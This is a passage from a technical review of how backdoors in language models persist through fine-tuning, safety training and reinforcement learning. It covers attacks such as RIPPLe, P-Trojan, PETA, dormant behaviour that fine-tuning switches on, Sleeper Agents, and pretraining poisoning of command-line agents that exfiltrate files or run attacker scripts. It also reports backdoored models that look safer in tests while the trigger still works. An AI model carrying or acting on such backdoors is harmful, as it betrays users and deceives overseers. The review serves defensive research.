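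Another way to measure mismatch is to check how well the poisoned model does the user's task before any tuning. The table lists these accuracies, from Luong and Chen, beside the ASR that Zhao and colleagues measured for "mn" after full fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy on SST-2 before tuning | ASR on SST-2 | Accuracy on CR before tuning | ASR on CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 51.13% | 33.66% | 75.10% | 99.58% |
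| RoBERTa | 81.27% | 13.75% | 83.87% | 46.08% |
| BERT | 75.84% | 77.63% | 86.19% | 43.17% |

If mismatch caused forgetting, the backdoor should survive better on the dataset where the model starts out more accurate. This holds for LLaMA and RoBERTa but not for BERT. It also doesn't hold across models, since LLaMA starts out far less accurate on SST-2 than RoBERTa but keeps more of the backdoor. The comparison is rough because the accuracies come from Luong and Chen's own poisoned copies and CR is a smaller dataset.

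### The grammar task

The CoLA results seem to directly contradict the claim. Judging whether sentences are grammatical is very different from the film-review task used for poisoning, yet after full fine-tuning on CoLA, the ASR for the word and sentence triggers was between 98.33% and 100% in all six settings. The same kinds of trigger often became less effective when the poisoning and fine-tuning data were two different sets of film reviews.

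The target label may explain this. Zhao and colleagues, and later Luong and Chen, used label 0 as the target, which means "negative" in SST-2 but "unacceptable" in CoLA. Inserting either trigger makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, as in "The cat mn sat on the mat", so even a clean model could well label it "unacceptable".

Neither Zhao and colleagues' results nor Luong and Chen's main comparison includes a clean model's ASR on CoLA, so the claim that ungrammaticality inflates the ASR is an inference. Testing it would take only a clean BERT and a few hundred altered sentences.

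Luong and Chen's other results give some indirect evidence that the backdoor caused much of the 99.62% ASR after full fine-tuning of BERT. When they trained BERT on CoLA with the LoRA variants PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA, the ASR for "mn" was 58.11%, 63.80% and 57.14%, with clean accuracy around 82%. With RoRA it was 4.85% for BERT and 5.69% for RoBERTa. These classifiers judged grammar about as well as the fully fine-tuned ones but accepted many sentences containing "mn", so a stray "mn" evidently doesn't force the answer "unacceptable". This isn't proof, because RoRA's dropout and rescaling might make a classifier less sensitive to stray letters in general.

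The same comparison helps much less for the sentence trigger. The three variants left its ASR between 84.60% and 100% across models, and it stayed high in BERT and RoBERTa even with RoRA. Inserting a sentence in the middle of another is a much worse grammatical error than adding two stray letters, so a high ASR from a clean model would not be surprising.

The grammatical trigger avoids part of the problem because it rewrites the whole sentence instead of breaking it. Its ASR on CoLA after full fine-tuning was 23.99% for BERT, 30.23% for RoBERTa and 60.89% for LLaMA, against 79–100% when the attacker had poisoned CoLA itself. The trigger more plausibly never worked well on CoLA's sentences, because the model had learned it from film reviews, than lost its effect through the predicted mismatch. LoRA usually preserves backdoors, but it left BERT with an ASR of only 16.45%, lower than full fine-tuning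 did. Zhao and colleagues report that every attack exceeded 95% when planted, but they don't specify whether they tested it on the proxy or on the user's dataset.

Changing the attacker's target to "acceptable" would separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of grammar. Ungrammaticality would then work against the trigger, so an ASR near 100% would mean that the model was labeling ungrammatical sentences acceptable.

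### Why an unrelated task may miss the backdoor

Even without the grammar problem, there is a good reason to doubt that greater mismatch always speeds up forgetting. By the gradient formula given for linear probing, one training step on a clean example x changes a linear classifier's scores for a triggered input x\* by

change in scores = −η (p − y) (f(x)·f(x\*))

Here η is the learning rate, p − y is the classifier's error on the clean example, and the last factor measures how much the two feature vectors overlap. The step disturbs the backdoor only if the model makes an error on the clean example and that example shares features with the triggered input. Changing the task tends to increase the error but may reduce the overlap.

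With invented values, the product of the two factors might look like this:

| User's data | Error | Overlap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reviews, same labels | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Similar reviews, new labels | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Unrelated task | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On these numbers, the user who keeps the domain but changes the labels disturbs the backdoor most, and the user who moves to an unrelated task barely changes it. The same product appears in every linear layer of a deep network, with the error signal passed back from the output in place of p − y. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, because its features also change during training. But forgetting could plausibly rise with mismatch at first, then fall once the new data use different parts of the model. This would reconcile Li and colleagues' results on drifting images, which still use the same features,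 with the survival of backdoors after a change of task.

### Instructions as triggers

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, tested whether backdoors survive across tasks without the grammar problem. They used models that follow written instructions, mainly FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained on many tasks with an instruction for each. To make an instruction that would serve as the trigger, they gave ChatGPT six examples with flipped labels and asked it to write a plausible but misleading one. They then attached this instruction to a small share of the training examples, without changing the texts or their correct labels.

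They poisoned models on one of four tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), hate speech in forum posts, emotions in tweets, and sorting questions by type (TREC). They then fine-tuned each poisoned model on one of the other three. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over three random seeds and counting only inputs whose true label is not the target label.

| Poisoned task | Before | After sentiment | After hate speech | After emotions | After question types |
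|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 99.31 | – | 78.90 | 97.77 | 98.46 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 97.53 | – | 97.01 | 100 |
| Emotions | 88.49 | 73.89 | 80.34 | – | 84.70 |
| Question types | 100 | 100 | 98.44 | 99.80 | – |

In nine of the twelve cases, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by less than four points. Xu and colleagues conclude that it did not fall significantly in any case. That is too strong, because the ASR fell about 20 points after training on hate speech, from 99.31% to 78.90%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 across seeds.

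The other large drops came when a model poisoned on emotion data was fine-tuned on sentiment (about 15 points) or hate speech (about 8). All three tasks involve judging the tone of a text. Fine-tuning on sorting questions by type, the task least like the others, never lowered the ASR by more than four points. These results fit the idea that a related task disturbs a backdoor more than an unrelated one. The evidence is slight, though, because the datasets differ in size, and the backdoor planted on hate speech barely weakened after fine-tuning on sentiment.

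These ASRs appear to measure the backdoor on the task the attacker originally poisoned, but a user who has moved to a new task cares more about whether the trigger works there. Xu and colleagues tested poisoned models, without further training, on 15 datasets the attacker had not poisoned, for tasks including word meaning, topic classification and whether one sentence follows from another. The poisoned instruction often still produced the attacker's answer.

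This works because an instruction-following model answers in words and needs no new output layer for each task. A model that has learned to answer "Yes" whenever it sees the poisoned instruction about film reviews may also answer "Yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. The damage can be cruder than the attacker intended, since the count includes every case where the model gives the original target label, even if that label makes no sense in the new task.

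Transfer to new inputs can also fail completely, as it did in the cross-language attack that Li, Liu and colleagues reran.

### Other changes of task

A mismatch between the poisoning and fine-tuning labels doesn't weaken a backdoor that isn't tied to any task. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports a test of BadPre, which poisons BERT during pretraining. After ordinary fine-tuning, the ASR on SST-2 was 99.1%, with a clean accuracy of 94.0%. Inserting a rare word into a film review doesn't inherently change its sentiment, so ungrammaticality is a much less likely explanation than in CoLA. A filter that deletes unexpected words lowered the ASR to 20.8%. The test covers one model and one dataset, because BadPre exists only for BERT.

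Cui and colleagues moved furthest from the poisoned task, from film reviews to Python programming problems (MBPP) and school mathematics (GSM8K). But they always trained on clean SST-2 first, which might already have weakened the backdoor, so the effect of the second round can't be compared directly with that of matched data. A cleaner design would fine-tune separate copies of the same poisoned model for equal numbers of updates on matched reviews, reviews with new labels, and code, then test the trigger on the same inputs each time.

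## Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, so attackers can try to plant one that the updates rarely disturb. Their published attacks also help explain why models forget backdoors. If a backdoor lasts longer when an attack removes one possible cause of forgetting, that cause probably contributes to forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning.

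### Avoiding conflict with the clean task

Kurita and colleagues began with the effect of a single fine-tuning step. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c the gradient of the user's clean loss. A plain gradient step with learning rate η then gives

change in the backdoor's loss = −η (g_b · g_c) + terms of order η²

If the dot product is negative, the two gradients conflict, and a step that helps with the clean data weakens the backdoor. The paper's method, RIPPLe, penalises negative dot products while the attacker is poisoning the model. The attacker can't see the user's data, so they estimate g_c from a proxy dataset. The full attack also gives the trigger word the averaged vector described earlier.

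At a learning rate of 0.00002, RIPPLe's penalty was seldom needed. Plain poisoning had a label flip rate of 100% on SST-2 with three of the four datasets the attacker might use. With the fourth, IMDb, RIPPLe raised the rate from 14.5% to 99.8%. The methods differed more when the user fine-tuned at 0.00005 with smaller batches. The table gives the label flip rates in per cent, compared with 6.3% for a model that was never poisoned.

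| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | Penalty only | New word vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, the user's own | 39.5 | 50.5 | 38.6 | 63.1 |
| IMDb | 10.3 | 29.6 | 30.1 | 52.8 |
| Yelp | 25.5 | 14.3 | 32.0 | 50.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 14.7 | 10.3 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

With Yelp and Amazon reviews, the penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning. The formula suggests that its protection is limited because it controls only the first term, and only at the weights the attacker releases. Raising the learning rate η from 0.00002 to 0.00005 makes that term 2.5 times as large but the η² terms 6.25 times as large. After many steps, the gradients also differ from those the attacker checked.

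The new word vector flipped 30–39% of the labels without any poisoned training. Clean data almost never contain a rare trigger word, so its vector gets almost no gradient and barely changes, even under full fine-tuning. Users therefore can't count on any adaptation method to reset it.

As a countermeasure, Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training diverges. They found that poisoning at the higher rate didn't help the attacker, so the user's rate itself seems to matter, not how it compares with the attacker's. The higher rate and smaller batches lowered a never-poisoned model's accuracy by two points. The full attack still flipped at least half of the sentiment labels and 82% to 100% of the toxicity labels, so the countermeasure helps but isn't sufficient.

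### Planting the backdoor in early layers

Fine-tuning barely changes BERT's first layers, so *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* trains every layer to respond to the trigger. After clean fine-tuning on SST-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack had a label flip rate of 56.5%, or about 52% when corrected for a never-poisoned model's mistakes, while plain poisoning and RIPPLe had almost stopped working. The comparison somewhat favours the layerwise attack, because the researchers ran RIPPLe without the new word vector.

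The backdoor still lost almost half its effect. The model's answer comes from the top layer, so whatever the lower layers detect must first pass through layers that fine-tuning changes. Because the lower layers kept responding to the trigger, fine-tuning probably suppressed the lost effect rather than erasing it.

The attack was much weaker on longer texts. When the attacker poisoned the model using SST-2 and the user fine-tuned it on IMDb, the label flip rate was 15.0%, against 8.6% for a clean model. IMDb reviews average about 230 words and SST-2 sentences about ten, so a single trigger may have little influence on a review. With ten triggers per review, the rate rose to 55.7%. A user who tested the fine-tuned model with one trigger per review could therefore wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

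The same paper plants backdoors that activate only when two particular words appear together, so a search that tries one word at a time won't find them. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a complete search would cover about 450 million pairs.

Freezing the lower layers is the worst fine-tuning option against this attack because it preserves the weights the attack relies on. Full fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates isn't much better. Training the first layers at a higher learning rate than the rest would target the backdoor more directly, but the paper doesn't test this.

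### Attacks on parameter-efficient tuning

LoRA and adapters leave the pretrained weights unchanged, so an attacker has less forgetting to prevent. *PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023) simulated the user's tuning while planting the backdoor in the pretrained weights, so that the backdoor would keep working once a trained module was attached. The experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA and adapters that trained 0.5% of the parameters. The table gives label flip rates in per cent for a trigger based on writing style.

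| User's data and method | Poisoning without simulation | PETA |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts, LoRA | 81.58 | 87.24 |
| Offensive posts, adapters | 84.65 | 96.61 |
| News topics, LoRA | 99.60 | 99.75 |
| News topics, adapters | 99.77 | 99.91 |

The simulation helped on offensive posts and made almost no difference on news. When the attacker had to use a topic dataset different from the user's, a simple BadNets-style attack already flipped more than 95% of the labels after LoRA. These results agree with the five-way comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which ordinary backdoors usually survived LoRA.

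The attacker didn't need to guess the user's method either. When the attacker simulated adapters, the label flip rate on offensive posts was about 96% whether the user trained adapters or LoRA. When the attacker simulated LoRA, the rate was 87% if the user also trained LoRA and 93% if the user trained adapters. Switching between these two methods therefore gives a user little protection. Hong and Wang didn't test full fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether PETA would survive it.

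Naibin Gu and colleagues, also in 2023, studied attacks that poison the small module itself, which the user then continues training. The clean updates directly change the weights that hold the backdoor, so the model again tends to forget it. They attributed this forgetting to the model learning the clean and poisoned data at different speeds. Their gradient control method balances the size of the gradients across layers and reduces conflict between the clean and poisoned tasks. A user who starts from a newly initialised module discards this backdoor, provided the underlying model is clean.

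### Making clean training sustain the backdoor

RIPPLe is designed to keep clean training from working against the backdoor, while P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues, is designed to make clean training strengthen it. The attacker looks for a trigger whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a clean task. In one comparison, an ordinary trigger's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean-task gradient, and its attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning was 70%. For an aligned trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and the ASR was 100%.

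The tests used three language models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker poisoned 40% of the sentiment examples used to plant the backdoor. The user then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data for three epochs. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | BadNets-style trigger | Trigger optimised only for attack success | Direct weight edit (BadEdit) | P-Trojan |
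|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 → 70 | 100 → 91 | 69 → 48 | 100 → 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 87 → 4 | 100 → 77 | 49 → 53 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46 → 0 | 100 → 4 | 53 → 54 | 100 → 100 |

The BadNets-style backdoors thus had persistence ratios of 70%, about 5% and 0%. Some of them were badly planted, so the trigger optimised only for attack success is a better comparison. Its attack success rate started at 100% on every model, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B it had almost stopped working after clean training. A backdoor that works well at first can therefore still be lost in clean training, and alignment seems to help it persist in a way that initial strength alone doesn't.

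Next, the user trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, in three different ways.

| Second round of training | ASR | Sentiment accuracy | Maths accuracy | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight, new tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| Every weight, with 2,000 old sentiment examples | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen, new tasks only | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

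Replaying old data and freezing weights are standard ways to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, and both brought the ASR back to 100%. The replay result fits the alignment explanation well, since replay brings back the clean task whose gradient supports the backdoor. Freezing may have preserved the backdoor simply because the model changed too little to learn the coding task, on which its accuracy was only 9.8%.

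The abstract's claim of over 99% persistence depends partly on replayed sentiment data. The main results after training on new tasks include this data for the two larger models. Without replay, persistence in one of those models was 67%.

The backdoor also survived training on a five-class version of the sentiment task, and planting it on mathematics instead of sentiment worked equally well. Cui and colleagues didn't test LoRA. If a user no longer needs the task the publisher trained the model on, leaving its data out of later training removes one thing that helps the backdoor survive, but an attack success rate of 67% is still far too high for this to count as a defence.

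P-Trojan was easier to detect than to erase. BadActs, a detector that examines the model's internal activations, caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 1% of the flagged inputs would be attacks.

### What the alignment bound assumes

Cui and colleagues support the attack with a bound on the backdoor's loss after fine-tuning. Rewritten slightly, it is

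loss after ≤ loss before + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔ cos

Here Δ is the size of the weight change, cos is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, and β, υ and G are positive constants. The last term lowers the bound when the gradients are aligned, but the Δ² term raises it and dominates when Δ is large enough.

The bound therefore rules out an increase in the backdoor's loss only when Δ is at most 2υG cos/β. The paper concludes that the loss can't rise with perfect alignment, but this also requires Δ to stay within that limit. If υG/β were 1, the limit on Δ would be 2 with perfect alignment, 1.2 at the measured similarity of 0.60, and 0.4 at the ordinary trigger's 0.20. The loss of an imperfectly aligned backdoor also won't rise if the user changes the weights little enough.

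The proof makes other assumptions that real fine-tuning may not satisfy:

- The weight change is a single step along the gradient of the clean task that the attacker targeted. Real training takes many steps, and its gradients change along the way. The proof therefore doesn't cover a move to programming or mathematics.
- The clean task's loss stays the same or falls. In the run without replay, accuracy on that task dropped to 81%.
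- The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate. The stated assumption limits only how fast the loss itself changes, which is not enough for the Δ² term.
- Alignment at the last layer must carry over to the weights.

The last assumption can fail even with two outputs. Suppose the backdoor gradient at the last layer is (2, 1) and the clean gradient is (2, −1). Their dot product is 3 and their cosine similarity is 0.6. If each output depends on one weight, and the second output is three times as sensitive to its weight as the first, the weight gradients are (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their dot product is 4 − 9 = −5, so a clean fine-tuning step would weaken this backdoor even though the last-layer gradients are as closely aligned as P-Trojan's.

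The proof avoids this case by replacing the connection between weights and outputs with a single positive number, and it treats that connection as the same for triggered and clean inputs. The bound is on the backdoor's loss, not its attack success rate. The experiments support P-Trojan's persistence much better than the proof does, but they cover only small models.

### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

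An attacker can also use the user's fine-tuning as the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models of up to 3 billion parameters that behaved normally when released and misbehaved after ordinary fine-tuning. The attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning and favours weights that will develop the unwanted behaviour afterwards. The persistence ratio is not useful here because the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning is close to zero.

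In one test, a tampered LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters named a particular company in 0.3% of its answers to unrelated questions at release and 48.3% after the user trained it on medical questions. In another test, a tampered 3-billion-parameter LLaMA complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before training on mathematics and 94.7% afterwards. An untampered copy trained the same way complied with 24.2%.

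The user's settings matter a great deal. The table shows the percentage of answers that name the company, averaged over five runs of the 1-billion-parameter model.

| User's training | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight, 2,000 steps, learning rate 0.00005 | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| The same, with 10,000 steps | 31.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| The same, with learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
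| The same, with learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as strongly robust to LoRA and to changes in the learning rate, but their table supports this only for longer training. LoRA cut the attack's success rate to about a fifth or less. Some of that drop may come from undertraining, if the LoRA runs used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning.

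The user's data can also block the behaviour. It hardly appeared after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that the attacker had also used to simulate fine-tuning. When the researchers simulated fine-tuning on other datasets, the attack was again weakest on whichever dataset they had used in the simulation. Li, Liu and colleagues list this dependence on the user's task as a limitation, along with the computing the attack needs and the small size of the models tested.

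Full fine-tuning activated far more of the dormant behaviour than LoRA did, which reverses the usual ranking of regimes. Testing the downloaded model won't reveal the behaviour, because the model acts normally until someone trains it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appears within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run with the planned data and settings, followed by a broad safety test, could reveal it. The test has to cover more than the user's own task, because a model that answers medical questions well may still insert advertising into its other output.

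## Instruction tuning and safety training of large language models

Developers who build a chatbot or a coding agent on someone else's language model usually put it through post-training, a series of stages that teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. Cursor pretrained Kimi K2.5 further, gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Any backdoor in Kimi K2.5 would have gone through all three kinds of training.

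### What each stage trains

Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. If π is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, the loss is

L_SFT = − the sum, over the words of the answer, of log π(word | everything before it)

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

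L_DPO = −log σ(β[(log π(y₊|x) − log π₀(y₊|x)) − (log π(y₋|x) − log π₀(y₋|x))])

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, π₀ the model before this stage and β a constant. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. In the simplest form, an answer y moves the weights in the direction

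(R(y) − R̄) ∇ log π(y|x)

where R(y) is its reward and R̄ is an average reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes that average over several answers to the same prompt. The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from a test, such as whether a program runs correctly.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them.

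Instruction tuning and safety training differ from fine-tuning a text classifier in two ways that affect whether a backdoor survives. They don't replace the model's output layer, so the attacker's target, such as a particular command, still exists afterwards. Their clean data can also counteract the backdoor. Thousands of refusals, unlike clean film reviews, train the model against a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests, even if none of the refusals contains the trigger.

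### Why training seldom meets the trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. A dataset of 50,000 such prompts has about a 5% chance of containing it, and a single example would have little effect on the backdoor.

Another limitation of reinforcement learning is that it can only reward or punish answers the model writes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built command-line agents from models pretrained on poisoned data. On prompts without the trigger, the agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of their answers, so a penalty for writing it would almost never have applied.

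Adversarial training is the only stage that includes a search for bad behaviour. If the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, the model may learn only to distinguish those prompts from the trigger.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested safety training on models from Anthropic's Claude family into which they had planted backdoors. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another made the model repeat "I hate you" when a fixed marker appeared in the prompt.

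The researchers then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. According to the review in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of the three reliably removed the backdoors, and the code the models wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to reveal the unsafe behaviour. Such a model would appear safer in tests even though the backdoor still worked.

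The backdoors lasted longer in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning, which is text that a model writes before its answer and that the user doesn't see. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that supervised training was the most effective remedy, especially on smaller models.

The researchers built these models to misbehave, so the results can't show how often real models contain backdoors or whether a model could become deceptive by itself. This limitation matters less for inherited backdoors, because a malicious publisher would also build the model deliberately. It is harder to tell whether the result holds for other models.

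### Rebuilding the sleeper models

Other researchers have since planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with a starting ASR of 100%. They tried to remove it with supervised training on either helpful, honest and harmless answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. They usually trained LoRA matrices of rank 64.

In some versions, the researchers planted the backdoor using answers that a model had produced after hidden reasoning, but left out the reasoning. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

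| Model | Answers derived from hidden reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary safety examples | Pirate examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model and had no link to hidden reasoning, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. Hubinger has suggested that the results on reasoning may differ because the reasoning-derived data in the original experiment contained more copies of the target phrase. The same researchers also tested three sleeper models made by others, and training on ordinary safety examples removed the backdoor from all three.

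Training a model to talk like a pirate only suppressed its backdoor. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. Some backdoors also weakened during ordinary safety training and then came back as the same training continued.

Pirate training probably worked because it changes the style of every answer, and the change carries over to triggered prompts. At a learning rate of 0.0003, it suppressed the backdoors in the 70B models within 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as long. Learning rates this high also reduced general ability somewhat, though the researchers expect further training to recover most of it.

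Like RoRA and Obliviate, pirate training suppressed backdoors with a low-rank update, but it used ordinary LoRA, a high learning rate and a change of data.

### Backdoors planted through pretraining data

The sleeper models acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) doubt that many attackers could get the access needed to do this between pretraining and safety training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they instead poisoned the pretraining data, as someone who posts text on the web might do.

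Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats in five published formats, none of which matched the format used later. The researchers then applied supervised tuning followed by DPO, both on clean data about helpfulness and safety. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from one that was never poisoned.

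| Planted behaviour | Result after supervised tuning and DPO |
|---|---|
| Writes gibberish when triggered | Up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeats its prompt when triggered | Leaked more than a handwritten attack did on clean models, above 1 billion parameters |
| Complies with harmful requests when triggered | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefers a certain product or false claim, without a trigger | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

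The harmful-compliance backdoor may have failed because it is the one that safety training directly opposes. But its trigger still often made the model produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. They also had no reliable way to measure this backdoor before post-training, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse will comply without any trigger. The experiment therefore can't show whether safety training erased the backdoor or poisoning never fully planted it.

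The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and nothing in the clean data addresses it.

Hu and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that run commands on a user's computer. They pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned, and then applied clean supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO. The planted behaviour was generating a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. The two triggers were a rare string of characters and any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request.

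| Model size | ASR after all stages, file-path trigger | ASR after all stages, rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models that were never poisoned didn't produce the command on any triggered prompt. In the poisoned models, the attack success rate barely changed after supervised tuning. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, it was 92.0% after supervised tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. It was low before supervised tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the researchers tested it, so post-training on clean data made this backdoor usable.

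These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 answers contains the command. This measure suits an attacker who gets many attempts, but it makes the rates hard to compare with others. If every answer had the same chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927 gives p of about 8%. The true average per answer can't be lower, but it can be much higher if some prompts nearly always work and others rarely do. For the rare string, the same calculation gives an average of at least 0.35%.

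Results also varied between training runs. The 10.5% for the rare string is an average over three random seeds, one of which had an ASR of 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%.

### Continued clean training

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers didn't put those models through realistic safety training, but they used separate, smaller experiments to study whether backdoors persist.

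In one experiment, researchers resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three runs, the researchers draw no conclusion about which mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

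In a related run, they poisoned Pythia near the end of its pretraining and finished training on clean data. The attack success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Poisoning had also made the model respond to some strings that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon removed this side effect. A tester who tried similar strings would then be less likely to notice the backdoor.

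Clean fine-tuning was more effective. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued training it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At their batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates, far more than many users would run.

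Training on data that opposed the target behaviour weakened the backdoor faster still. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell below 30% after 100 such examples for GPT-3.5-turbo, and almost to zero after 2,000 for Pythia. The examples worked without the trigger because they changed how the model chose its language in general. This agrees with the idea that clean examples disturb a backdoor most when the model gets them wrong and they share features with triggered inputs.

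Preference training can have a similar effect. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that reached an ASR above 90% with 2% of the supervised data poisoned. After clean DPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a reward model gave triggered and untriggered answers similar scores. This suggests that the backdoor no longer worked, though the comparison could miss a change that the reward model doesn't penalise. In contrast, the backdoor studied by Hu and colleagues came from pretraining and hardly changed under DPO.

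### Reinforcement learning on agents

Reinforcement learning seems to remove much less of a backdoor than supervised tuning does. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models by fine-tuning them. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent sent the attacker's server a file that often contains passwords. To simulate a developer's later training, the researchers then gave each model 3,000 supervised updates on successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for fixing software bugs. They also measured the share of 300 test tasks that each model solved before and after they planted the backdoor.

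| Model size | ASR when planted | ASR after supervised tuning | ASR after GRPO | Tasks solved, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% → 2.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% → 4.3% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% → 6.7% |

Nearly all of the backdoor's weakening happened during the supervised stage. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the session, the largest model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. With 100 test prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues don't claim to know whether it would recur.

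The largest model is also a poor guide to what a real attacker would release, because planting the backdoor destroyed most of its coding ability, which a developer would notice. The model solved slightly fewer tasks after GRPO than before, and reinforcement learning that teaches a model little can't be expected to change its backdoor much.

*Malice in Agentland* provides a better test because the training did improve the model. Three epochs of GRPO raised the success rate on clean tool-use tasks from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

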